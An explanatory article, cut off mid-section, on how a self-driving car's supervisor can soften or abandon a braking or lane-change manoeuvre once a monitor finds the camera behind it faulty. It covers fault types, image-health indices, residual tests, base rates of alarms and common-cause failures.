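# Overriding a Self-Driving Car's Decision When Its Sensor Evidence Proves Unreliable

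## The problem: an action under way and a sensor that cannot be trusted

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates based on data from its sensors. Cameras, radar (which measures distance by radio echo) and lidar (which does the same with laser pulses) feed software that estimates what surrounds the car and chooses a manoeuvre. Sensors can fail when mud covers a lens, a connector works loose or low sun washes out an image. If the car finds the fault before acting, it can disregard the reading. The difficulty arises when it finds the fault only after starting a manoeuvre, because the reason for that manoeuvre is then in doubt.

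### Two cases

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its front camera reports a stationary object 60 m ahead. The driving software brakes hard, at 6 m/s². Half a second later, a diagnostic program reports that something is obscuring the camera's lens. By then the car has slowed to 17 m/s and covered about 9 m, so the object, if there is one, is about 51 m away.

The car has some room to brake less hard or later. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which is 33 m for the original braking. If the car eased off to 3 m/s² at the half-second mark, it would still stop 2 or 3 m before the object. If it instead released the brakes and held 17 m/s, it could wait about 1.6 seconds, brake at 6 m/s² again and still stop in time. The end of that wait is the *point of no return*, the last moment at which a car can still safely abandon an action, or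 safely carry out one it has postponed.

Braking of this kind is a *committed action*, meaning a manoeuvre that the vehicle has chosen and begun to carry out. The program that flagged the lens is a *monitor*. It runs *second-order checks*, which test whether a source of evidence can be trusted, while the ordinary perception software detects what is on the road. A *supervisor*, which is either another piece of software or a person, has the authority to act on the result. The supervisor *overrides* the committed action by stopping, softening or replacing it.

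Both overriding and failing to override can hurt someone. A *false override* occurs when the monitor mistakenly distrusts a clean lens and the brakes are released for a real object, which the car might then hit. A *missed override* occurs when the road ahead is empty but the car keeps braking hard because of a smear of mud on the lens, and the driver behind might then hit the car. For example, a driver following 20 m back who brakes just as hard, but 1.5 seconds later, runs into the car at a closing speed of about 9 m/s. If the car had eased its braking to 3 m/s² after half a second, the same driver would have stayed clear by almost 9 m.

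In the opposite case, the same car starts to change lanes on a motorway because a rear-facing camera shows the next lane empty, but a motorcycle is coming up in that lane. Shortly after the car begins to move across, the monitor finds the camera faulty.

The sensible response differs between the two cases, even if the fault is the same. In the braking case, the suspect evidence was a reason for caution. Without it the caution loses its support, but braking more gently still carries little risk and gives other sensors time to gather evidence. In the lane change, the suspect evidence indicated that the move was safe. Without it the car is moving into a space it has no information about, while its forward sensors still cover the lane it is leaving. By default, then, the car should soften the braking in the first case and abandon the lane change in the second, unless it is already so far across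 that turning back would be more dangerous than continuing.

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, give a compact way to write this down. Out of everything the car could do, let *A*_env be the actions that its picture of the surroundings permits and *A*_int the actions that its own condition permits. The admissible actions are those in both sets:

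*A*_adm = *A*_env ∩ *A*_int

Their example of a restriction from the internal side is that a vehicle with insufficient sensor coverage to its rear should avoid lane changes, which is close to the mirror case. They also describe an automated vehicle with no rear coverage that is about to go straight over an intersection. The missing coverage hardly matters there, because the vehicle's sensors cover every arm of the crossing. How serious a fault is depends on what the car is doing. However, the scheme fits a car choosing its next move better than one halfway through a move. A car already straddling the lane line can no longer avoid a lane change, and both ways out pass through space that the broken camera was supposed to cover.

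### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

A fault in the camera that reported an object does not show that the road is clear. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987) distinguishes two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for believing something. *Rebutting* evidence is a reason to believe the opposite. *Undercutting* evidence is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, and someone then learns that red lamps are shining on it. Its looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is red, though it may still be red.

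The obscured lens undercuts the camera's evidence that something is in the road, because it removes the car's reason for believing the camera. A working radar that swept the same stretch of road, and would have detected anything solid, rebuts the claim itself if it finds nothing. In the mirror case, the rear camera's failure likewise removes the car's reason for thinking that nobody is in the next lane, without showing that anyone is there.

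Suppose the chance of a stationary object at that spot was one in ten thousand before the camera reported anything. If a fully blocked lens would have produced the same report whether or not an object was there, the report carries no information, and the chance returns to one in ten thousand, or to whatever the other sensors support, rather than to zero. Real faults are seldom this clear-cut. A half-covered lens can still give a usable picture through the other half, and the monitor may be wrong. The cause of the fault can also be evidence about the road, as when the dirt on the lens is spray from a lorry just ahead.

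A supervisor can therefore be right that the camera is unreliable but wrong that the road is clear. If the lens was dirty and a stalled van was also in the way, releasing the brakes does not count as a false override in the strict sense, because the original evidence was bad, but the car still hits the van.

### From sensor to action

Driving software repeats a loop many times a second in which it senses, estimates what is around the car, plans a movement and acts. Even after the car has committed to braking, the software in effect decides again on each pass to keep braking. The action is still hard to undo, partly because the car may already have lost speed or crossed a lane line. The estimating stage also carries objects forward from one pass to the next, so an obstacle detected through a dirty lens can stay in the estimate after the software has stopped using the camera's data.

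*Towards Minimally Conscious Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2020) describes a version of the loop that allows second-order checks. The design applies to any machine in which computers control physical processes, including driverless cars and aircraft. Each sensor sends the control unit a reading and a grade for the reading's accuracy, such as insufficient, low, fair or excellent. The motors and other moving parts report how fully they carried out the control unit's instructions. The control unit gathers all this information at once, interprets it in light of its current state and changes its strategy if necessary. It then computes the next instructions and broadcasts them to every module.

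In the braking case, when the monitor flags the sensor, the reading may stay the same while its grade drops, for example from excellent to insufficient. A control unit that received only readings would have nothing to react to, which is why Wiedermann and van Leeuwen hold that direct inputs alone are not enough to run such a machine safely. Their scheme assumes that the grade arrives with the reading, but here it arrives half a second after the car has acted. A design that grades only the present reading does nothing about the earlier ones.

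### Who has to respond

The division of labour between car and driver depends on the level of automation. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, the human is still the driver, keeps watch and must deal with whatever goes wrong. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged and, as Nolte and colleagues point out, also takes over the driver's job of monitoring the system.

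Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens after a failure. At Level 3, a "fallback-ready user" is expected to take over when the system issues a *takeover request*. If the user does not respond, the car may resort to a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4, the system must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state of lower risk, without human help. It does this by performing a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

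Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not drive. Responsibility for the same sudden braking therefore depends on the car. In an ordinary car with emergency braking, the driver remains responsible and can press the accelerator to override it. In a Level 3 car, ISO/SAE count avoiding crashes as part of the system's job. The braking example allows about a second and a half, so the system has to handle the braking, and a takeover request can at best affect the rest of the trip.

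On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must now make a documented safety case for these systems. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

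Engineers use the term *supervisory control* when one agent watches another and steps in. The term has two senses that are easy to confuse. The older one comes from Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who worked on remote manipulators in the 1960s. In his sense, a human gives a computer instructions from time to time, receives information back and intervenes when necessary, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment control loop by itself. A safety driver behind the wheel of a test vehicle is this kind of supervisor.

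In the second sense, both parties are software. Nolte and colleagues review one such design, by Törngren and colleagues, in which a nominal channel does the everyday driving and a supervisor channel monitors it. The supervisor channel also contains a reduced version of the driving function and can switch over to it. Nolte and colleagues object that it seems able only to switch, because no information from the supervisor feeds back into the nominal channel's decisions. They want a car to have both options. It should adapt its plans to the abilities it has left, and because replanning can take seconds, it may also need a separate layer that corrects critical errors much faster. Easing the brakes because of a dirty lens fits neither option well, since it may be too urgent to wait for a replan but needs a finer adjustment than a switch provides.

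### The response timeline

Every case of this kind runs through the same five moments.

| Moment | Braking case | Lane-change case |
|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | Dirt reaches the lens, at a time the car may never learn | The rear camera starts to give a false picture |
| The monitor recognises it | Half a second after braking starts | Shortly after the car starts to drift across |
| The supervisor decides on a response | Keep braking, ease off or release | Return, hold position or complete the change |
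| The vehicle carries it out | Brake pressure changes | Steering reverses or continues |
| The vehicle reaches a safe state | It has stopped, or drives at a speed its remaining sensors can support | It has settled in one lane |

The gap between the first two moments is the *detection delay*. It can differ from the half-second in the example, which is measured from the start of the braking. If the dirt landed ten minutes ago, the camera's detection of an object was suspect from the start, but if it landed a tenth of a second ago, the lens was clean when the camera detected the object and the braking was justified. If a monitor reports a fault without indicating when it began, the supervisor cannot distinguish these cases, which call for opposite responses.

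Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a car must detect a fault and react to it in less time than the fault needs to produce a hazardous event. When the car has already begun an action, it has less time than this limit suggests, because the reaction can be hazardous too. At 17 m/s, the car travels 1.7 m for every tenth of a second it spends deciding.

The car's final safe state can be a standstill or *degraded operation*, in which the car keeps driving at reduced speed or with some functions switched off. If a side camera fails, stopping in a live motorway lane may well be worse than carrying on slowly without changing lanes.

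### Whether the decision is "consciously taken"

Saying that a car consciously took a decision can mean something more modest than that the car has experiences. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call a machine *minimally conscious* if it has four properties. The first is self-knowledge, which is complete knowledge of its current state and of the data from all its parts. The second is self-monitoring, which is complete information on how well its sensors and motors are performing over time. The third is self-awareness, which means that this information determines the machine's behaviour and that the machine registers the changes it causes. The fourth is self-informing, which means that the machine broadcasts its state to all its modules whenever that state changes.

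They argue that all machines of this class should meet the definition, and that doing so would prevent accidents like the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610. They judged that driverless cars still fell short in 2020, mainly on self-informing. Their example is a navigation unit that does not learn of an impending engine failure and so cannot direct the car to a garage in time. Similarly, in the braking case, a finding about the lens is of little use if it never reaches the software holding the brakes on. But the standard is very demanding, because a car lacks "complete" information about a sensor's performance during the detection delay. They could name no machine deliberately built to meet the definition, and the closest they found was the smartphone.

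Another approach draws on *higher-order theories* of consciousness. On these theories, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, a mental state such as seeing a red apple is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) lists features of an AI system that would count as evidence of consciousness on such a view, including monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise, and agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with what the monitoring finds. A car that drops an obstacle from its estimate on learning that the lens is dirty does something like this, though its belief-forming system covers a narrow domain and is hardly general. Long and colleagues add that it remains unsettled whether any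 computation suffices for consciousness, so a match with one or two items on the list would be weak evidence. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) states that many artificial networks have explicit self-monitoring components "without any plausible higher-order phenomenology".

Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, denies that cars reflect. Anneborg borrows from the philosopher Ernest Sosa the idea that full knowledge has two orders: getting something right through competence, and judging competently whether one is in a position to do so. A self-driving car may manage the first. It can also detect that it is in no condition to drive, but Anneborg doubts whether this is reflection or just perception of its own state. The car has nothing to compare its own skill against, and if a passenger told it to drive home in unfit conditions, it would try.

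That last claim describes a design choice more than a limit of machines. Nolte and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle must assess how close it is to the edge of the conditions it was built for, and a car that did so could refuse the trip. The doubt about reflection is harder to answer, but an engineer can leave it unresolved. The supervisor needs the same things from a lens check whether it counts as reflecting or perceiving: a finding about the camera, an idea of when the fault began and a figure for how often such findings are wrong. Researchers who study language models already leave similar questions open. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for the belief-updating indicator and expressly makes no judgement on whether the models are conscious. Even Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proposed test for minimal consciousness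 looks only at behaviour. The tester interferes with the machine's sensors and motors and watches whether it goes on acting sensibly.

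## Establishing that the sensor is faulty

A camera can fail in dozens of ways, and no single check finds them all. A cut cable shows up within a fraction of a second, but a camera knocked half a degree out of alignment can produce sharp, well-lit, misleading images for weeks. Whether a monitor can establish that a camera is faulty in the half-second after the brakes come on therefore depends on the kind of fault and which checks are running. The rarer real faults are, the less likely it is that an alarm indicates one.

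### Where camera faults arise and how they show

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by root cause. Exteroceptive sensors observe the world outside the car. *Hardware* faults are damage or wear inside the sensor. *Environmental* faults have outside causes, such as rain, mud and glare. *Calibration* faults are errors in the numbers that relate the picture to the world, such as the direction the camera points. *Software* faults arise in the sensor's built-in programs, before any neural network detects objects in the picture. *Synergistic* faults are combinations of faults that behave differently from the individual faults. For example, a cracked lens can let in moisture, and the crack and the condensation then scatter light together.

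Many of the camera entries come from an earlier analysis by Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They went through a car's front camera part by part and worked out how each part could fail, why, and what would happen to the picture. The table combines the two schemes.

| Where the fault arises | Examples | What the car receives | Category |
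|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Crack, failed focus, stuck iris | A streaked, blurred or dark picture | Hardware |
| Mounting | A knock or vibration shifts the camera | A sharp picture with everything slightly out of place | Calibration |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, banding | Spots or stripes | Hardware |
| Image processing | Failed colour reconstruction or noise reduction | A pixelated, off-colour or grainy picture | Software |
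| Data link | Lost packets, frames out of order, a crashed driver program | Gaps, repeats or nothing | Software |
| Environment | Mud, ice, fog, low sun | Hidden patches or lost contrast | Environmental |

The category also affects which safety standard applies. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which include most hardware, calibration and software faults. Mud and fog fall mainly under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers the limits of equipment working as designed. The smeared lens in the braking example is therefore not a malfunction, and a diagnostic program that checks only for broken electronics will not detect it.

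A faulty camera may send the rest of the car no images, a frozen image, gradually worsening images, or images that look normal but are false. Missing images are the most obvious of these signs, but only seven of the 26 failures that Ceccarelli and Secci list can cause them, and only two, water inside the camera and a dead image processor, always do.

A frozen picture is harder to notice. The camera, or the software that reads it, repeats an old frame, so the road seems to stand still. Possenti and colleagues also wrote software that imitates sensor faults. It simulates a crashed camera driver by repeating the last good frame, and timing faults by delivering pictures between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds late. At 20 m/s, a picture 0.8 seconds old shows the road from 16 m further back.

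Gradual faults, such as a film of dirt, mist on the lens or a slow drift out of focus, are hard to date. If a camera stops sending images, the timestamp on its last frame shows when it failed. A film of dirt builds up slowly, so no single frame marks when the fault began.

The hardest faults to find leave the picture looking normal. If a knock turns the camera by half a degree, an object 60 m away appears about half a metre to one side of its true position. Possenti and colleagues consider calibration drift especially treacherous because the system keeps running while its sensors' readings slowly diverge.

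They suggest testing timestamps and frame order to detect missing or stale frames, measuring each sensor's health to detect dirt and wear, and comparing sensors to detect miscalibration. A monitor can also check whether successive readings from one sensor are consistent.

### Hardware diagnostics

The data link is the easiest part to check, because the computer should receive exactly what the camera sent. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes the tests in one widely used family of standards for camera connections. The camera sends a 32-bit checksum calculated from the picture. The car's computer repeats the calculation, and a different result means the data changed on the way. Random damage has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing this check. A frame counter reveals lost or repeated frames, and a message counter reveals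 a stalled transmission. The current version of the standard, from April 2024, also lets the computer authenticate the pictures to guard against deliberate tampering, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*.

Some image sensors also test themselves. Embedded Computing Design's *Advanced image sensors take automotive vision beyond 20/20* describes a product line that checks every frame for faults and reports them in the frame's metadata. The result therefore arrives with the image it concerns, much as in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's scheme of graded readings.

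An alarm from these tests is very reliable, because intact data practically never fails a checksum. Slides published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance (2025) put the error rate of the underlying link at one per vehicle lifetime. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the sensor is working, because a matching checksum confirms only that the computer received the picture the camera sent. If mud covers the lens, the picture can still have a matching checksum. A sensor that stamps an old picture with a new frame number would also pass.

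### Image health

To find mud, a monitor has to examine the picture itself, and simple rules can do part of this. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a monitor for surveillance cameras that checks for only two signs: a collapse of texture, which suggests that something covers the lens, and an abrupt change in the light or the scene. On one public test set, it caught 66.7% of the faults it was designed for and 1.6% of other faults. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of fault-free footage, but that is a short trial. A monitor that averaged one false alarm every three hours would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. Surveillance cameras are also easier to monitor than car cameras because their background hardly changes.

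A neural network can cover more kinds of damage. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained one to grade a single colour picture for twelve kinds of degradation: fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, defocus, glare, vignetting (darkened corners), sensor noise, exposure shift, image compression and lens occlusion. The network estimates a severity *s* between 0 and 1 for each. A formula then combines the twelve severities into a health index *H*:

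*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*k*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*k*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*k*₁₂

Aher assigned each mode a weight, the exponent *k*, according to its danger. The weights range from 0.76 for compression to 1.84 for lens occlusion, with fog at 1.30 and glare at 1.65. An index of 0.9 or more counts as healthy, one from 0.6 up to 0.9 as degraded, and one below 0.6 as critical.

The same severity can therefore lead to different verdicts. At a severity of 0.3, lens occlusion gives 0.7^1.84 = 0.52, which is critical, while compression gives 0.7^0.76 = 0.76, which is only degraded. If both occur together, the index is 0.52 × 0.76, or about 0.40. Multiplying also ensures that one bad score lowers the index noticeably even when the other eleven are healthy. If one severity were 0.3 and the rest zero, a plain average over the twelve modes would give 0.975, which would make the sensor look healthy.

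Real driving pictures rarely come with graded labels for dirt or blur, so Aher added artificial faults of known severity to clean pictures from KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded around Karlsruhe. The network's index differed from the one calculated from those severities by 0.064 on average (the mean absolute error). That is accurate enough to follow a trend, but the error is large compared with the healthy band, which is 0.1 wide, and with the 0.08 between the occluded lens, at 0.52, and the critical boundary above it.

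Aher then tested whether the index drops before an object detector starts to fail. Aher raised the severity of each fault in steps of 0.1 and ran YOLOv8, a standard object detector, on the same pictures. An index below 0.8 counted as a warning, and a 20% fall in the detector's mean average precision, a common score for how well it finds objects, counted as failure. In the seven modes where the detector failed, the warning always came first, by 0.47 ± 0.25 units of severity on average. The lead was 0.10 for motion blur, 0.50 for lens occlusion and 0.90 for compression. Three general-purpose measures of image quality and the detector's own confidence gave no advance warning. A method that measured how far a picture departed from clean ones gave a lead of 0.19.

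The compression result looks too good. Under Aher's own formula, compression brings the index below 0.8 only at a severity of about 0.25, but a lead of 0.90 on a scale that ends at 1 means that the network warned at a severity of 0.1 or lower. Without the compression result, the average lead is 0.40.

The monitor also issued warnings in the other five modes, which include glare and defocus, although the detector never reached the failure threshold in them. So a warning shows that the picture is poor, but the detection that triggered the braking may still be right. With lens occlusion, the fault in the braking example, the index barely tracked the detector's score (the correlation was 0.25), because a blot on the lens matters only if it covers something. Aher's network also maps the unreliable parts of the picture. Averaging the map inside the box around a detected object gives a reliability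 figure for that object, which is more useful to a car that is already braking than a grade for the whole picture.

The lead is measured in units of severity, so the warning time depends on how quickly the lens becomes blocked. If grime builds up steadily and takes ten minutes to block a clean lens completely, 0.47 units gives nearly five minutes of warning. If a lorry throws mud over the lens between one frame and the next, there is no warning, even though the network takes only about 2.3 milliseconds per picture on a powerful graphics card to register the change.

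Little is known about how well the index works on real faults rather than artificial ones. Without further training, the network identified fog, rain and snow in real driving pictures with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, but the severity of those conditions was not measured, so the pictures cannot be used to check the index. Aher does not report a false-warning rate for ordinary driving with a clean camera. The network also processes each frame separately, so it cannot distinguish lasting dirt from something that blows past.

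### Consistency over time

A single picture cannot reveal that it is a second old. To find that out, the monitor has to compare each reading with what earlier readings predict. The car's tracking software already makes such predictions, using an object's last position and the car's own speed to calculate where the object should appear next. The difference between reading and prediction is the *residual*. Noise makes residuals vary even when the sensor is healthy, so the monitor scales them by their usual spread:

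*d*² = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*

Here *r* is the list of residuals, one for each measured quantity, and *S* is their covariance matrix, which describes how large they normally are and how they vary together. For a single quantity, the formula reduces to the squared residual divided by the residual's variance. If the sensor is healthy and its errors follow a bell curve, *d*² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are quantities. The monitor raises an alarm when *d*² exceeds a threshold taken from that distribution. A threshold of 10.83 for one quantity, or 13.82 for two, gives a false alarm in 0.1% of tests on a healthy sensor.

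Suppose the car approaches a stationary object at a steady 20 m/s, its camera delivers ten frames a second, and the picture freezes when the object is 60 m away. The predicted distance falls by 2 m per frame while the reading stays at 60 m. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1 m, *d*² is 4 after one frame, which is unremarkable. After two frames it is 16, which is over the threshold, so the monitor detects the fault in 0.2 seconds.

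This works only if new readings don't alter the tracker's prediction. Most trackers correct themselves partway towards each new reading, which can hide a slow fault. If a sagging camera bracket adds 1 cm of error per frame and the tracker corrects by a fifth of the residual each time, the residual settles at 5 cm and *d*² at 0.0025, far below any practical threshold. After a minute the distance is wrong by 6 m. A monitor can catch such a drift by adding up small residuals over many frames, but detection takes longer.

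The test also assumes that the world behaves as predicted. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb or a driver ahead brakes sharply, even a working sensor produces a large residual. A supervisor that treats every large residual as a sensor fault will therefore tend to discount the camera's data in real emergencies, when the car needs it most.

Frequent testing causes more false alarms. If 0.1% of tests give a false alarm, running ten tests a second produces one every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour. Designers often respond by requiring several failed tests in a row, which again lengthens the delay.

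In the braking example, a simple test that needs no second sensor is to check whether the object's apparent size changes as the car approaches. Half a second after the brakes come on, the car has covered about 9 m of the 60 m. A real stationary object should then look about 18% larger, whereas a smear on the lens stays the same size. The test is less decisive for moving objects, since a van travelling at the car's speed would also stay the same size.

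### Comparison between sensors and the camera-only dispute

A monitor can check a camera's results against those of a second sensor. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tried this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One neural network detected objects in the camera images, another detected them in the lidar data, and a monitor compared the results. Sensors vary in range and field of view, so their results often differ harmlessly for distant objects. The monitor therefore compared only objects inside a "safe zone", which it calculated from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.

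The researchers put a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck. The lidar picked up a sparse cluster of points, which its network did not identify as a vehicle. When the poster entered the safe zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

Neither sensor was faulty. The camera accurately captured a poster, and the lidar detected a box that was really there. Stopping was reasonable because the box was solid whatever the poster showed, but the disagreement did not show which network to believe. The design calls for a majority vote among several networks, and two that disagree cannot form a majority. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that, even with redundancy, the car must still work out which version matches its surroundings. Their trial was a qualitative demonstration, so it gives no error rates.

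The same problem lies behind a long-running dispute over which sensors a car should carry. Tesla relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because, when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which to trust. He said Tesla had turned off the radar in its cars to make them safer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar and radar, holds that different types of sensor have different weaknesses, so each can cover for the others.

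Tesla's argument reflects a real problem. Radar signals that bounce off walls and barriers create ghost targets, as Possenti and colleagues note, and a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle will brake for those ghosts. But when two sensors disagree about whether an obstacle is there, at least one is usually wrong, and removing the other ends the disagreement without correcting the error. In the car park, a car with only a camera and its network would have mistaken the poster for a truck, with no conflicting reading from another sensor.

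Possenti and colleagues describe a typical case for mixed sensors, in which direct sunlight blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. A camera-only car can compare cameras whose views overlap and check whether an object grows in the image as it should, but fog or low sun can impair several cameras at once. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in poor visibility for this reason.

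The value of a second sensor depends mainly on whether the car can tell which sensor to trust in which conditions. If it cannot, the second sensor adds conflicts that the car has no good way to settle, as Musk argues. But checks on the sensors themselves can often settle them. If the camera reports an object, the radar does not, and a separate check has just found dirt over that part of the lens, the car has good reason to favour the radar, provided the radar can normally detect such an object. The case for mixed sensors is therefore strongest in a car that also monitors the condition of each one.

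Comparing sensors can also miss faults. Possenti and colleagues point out that software that merges data from several sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it. Miscalibrated sensors also look healthy when checked individually, so only a dedicated alignment check will find the error.

### Predicting the neural network's errors

The poster shows that a working camera can still lead the car to a false conclusion. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, reviews methods for detecting such errors as they happen. These methods can use the raw sensor data, the internal signals of the deep neural network (DNN), its final output or a mixture of these.

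The most convenient method uses the network's own confidence scores. These are often unrealistic, so researchers recalibrate them or estimate uncertainty from how much the answers vary across several networks or repeated runs of the same one. In Aher's results, the detector's confidence tracked its performance closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but fell too late to give any warning.

Other researchers train a separate model to estimate how well the network is performing, because there are no correct answers on the road to check its output against. This model can learn which patterns in the network's internal signals tend to precede a drop in accuracy. Like the network, it depends on its training examples, so it may not recognise a kind of failure that was absent from them.

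Another approach is to look for inconsistencies, for example between the software that detects objects and the software that tracks them. Yatbaz and colleagues object that this assumes there are enough correct results to expose the wrong ones. Finally, some systems keep a record of how the network performed under similar conditions, which helps little on a road unlike any in the record.

Aslam and colleagues also tested a monitor that flags scenes unlike the perception network's training data. When a person lay down in the road in front of the car, the monitor flagged the scene as an anomaly because the training data included pedestrians but none lying down, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised the alarm.

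In that case the camera was working, the obstacle was a real person, and the unfamiliar scene was a reason to stop. If a supervisor had treated the alarm as proof of a faulty sensor and released the brakes, the car would have driven at the person. An alarm about unfamiliar input is only undercutting evidence, which weakens the support for the sensor's reading without showing that the reading is false.

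### How much one alarm is worth

Even a very accurate monitor will be wrong most of the time if faults are rare enough. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 100,000 one-second windows of driving. The monitor raises an alarm in 99% of the windows that contain a fault and in 0.1% of those that do not. In 100,000 windows, or about 28 hours of driving, there will be one real fault, which the monitor will almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

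(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%.

A second alarm helps greatly if it is independent of the first. The chance of two alarms is then 0.99² when there is a fault and 0.001² when there is none, and the same calculation gives a 91% chance that the fault is real. But consecutive alarms from one monitor are rarely independent, because a cause of false alarms such as low sun will still be there a second later. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring in the following window, two alarms in a row mean only about a 2% chance of a real fault. A second check is more useful if it fails for different reasons. For example, an image-health alarm together with an object that does not grow as the car approaches is much stronger evidence than two image-health alarms.

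The starting figure of 1 in 100,000 describes ordinary driving, but a fault is more likely when a car has just braked hard based on one camera, because faulty cameras cause some of those brakings. If a fault caused one in ten of them, a single alarm with the same error rates would be right about 99% of the time. However, hard braking may also change the error rates, because it tips the car's nose down and can blur the picture. If that raised the false-alarm rate to 5%, the alarm would be right only about 69% of the time. A supervisor therefore needs the monitor's error rates for the situations in which it might override, since an average over all driving could mislead it badly.

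Real figures are hard to find. Ceccarelli and Secci could not assign credible risk ratings to the camera failures they listed because the reference data did not exist. The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of check. A checksum almost never raises a false alarm, so a single failure is convincing evidence of a data error, even though such errors are extremely rare. An image-health monitor that reacts to shadows and sun needs other evidence to support it before its alarm justifies much more than a closer look.

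### Common causes and the monitor's own faults

All these calculations are too optimistic when one event can disable several components at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Suppose two cameras each fail in 1 of 100,000 windows. If their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 of 10 billion windows. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both cameras, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a wave of spray, they fail together in about 1 of 10 million windows, a thousand times as often.

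Mixing sensor types removes some shared causes of failure but not all. A camera and a lidar may sit behind the same dirty windscreen, take their time from the same clock and feed the same computer. Possenti and colleagues warn that software that merges sensor data often assumes the sensors fail independently. Frozen frames and timing errors corrupt the data before the software merges it, and combined faults can look like heavy clutter or ordinary variation in the scene.

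A monitor can share a weakness with the system it monitors. Aher's network grades the same image that the object detector uses, so a frozen but sharp image of a clean road could earn an excellent health score. If the detector and the monitor were trained on similar images, both may fail in the same unfamiliar scene. The remedy is to combine checks that rely on different things, such as a frame counter, an image-health score and a radar.

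The monitor can also break down. If it stops, it raises no alarms, just as it would if the camera were healthy. ISO 26262 calls an undetected fault of this sort *latent*, because it does no harm until the camera fails too. A mistake in the settings can have the same effect. Ma and colleagues found that a rule meant to suppress false alarms during rapid changes in brightness can, with some settings, make one of the monitor's two alarms impossible to trigger. They derived a condition engineers can use to rule this out in advance.

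Engineers can check a monitor by periodically giving it an input with a known fault and confirming that it raises the alarm. They can also have it send a regular signal to a timer, which reports a fault if the signal stops. In the camera-link standard, the checksum covers the frame counter, so one check already protects another. Each of these safeguards could also fail, so engineers try to make the last one simple enough to test exhaustively, such as the timer.

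If the timer runs out while the car is braking, the supervisor can tell that the monitor has failed, but not whether the camera is faulty. The original evidence for braking is unchanged, but nothing is checking it any longer.

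## Removing the bad evidence from what the car believes

Once the monitor has found the front camera faulty, the car can stop using its images. In the braking example this changes little at first, because the software's picture of the road still contains an object 60 m ahead. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, studied a similar problem in language-model agents that had acted on false records in their own memory. They summarized the problem as "fault removal is not state recovery". The car has to find the beliefs that relied on the camera and withdraw them, while keeping whatever the other sensors still support.

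### Where old readings persist

Tracking software keeps a *track* for each object, a running estimate of its position and speed. It keeps the track for a while after detections stop, because real objects pass behind lorries and pillars.

The car may also use the camera to estimate its own position, for instance by measuring its distance from the lane markings. An error in that estimate misplaces every object relative to the lanes, including objects that only the radar detected. Predictions of where other road users will go are based on the tracks, so errors in the tracks cause errors in the predictions. Many planners also start from their previous plan and change it gradually to keep the ride smooth, so hard braking can continue briefly after the reason for it has gone.

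Deleting every track the camera contributed to would remove too much, including the radar's readings and the record of how each object had moved. The software in an Uber test car similarly discarded a pedestrian's tracking history before a fatal crash in 2018.

### Dependency records

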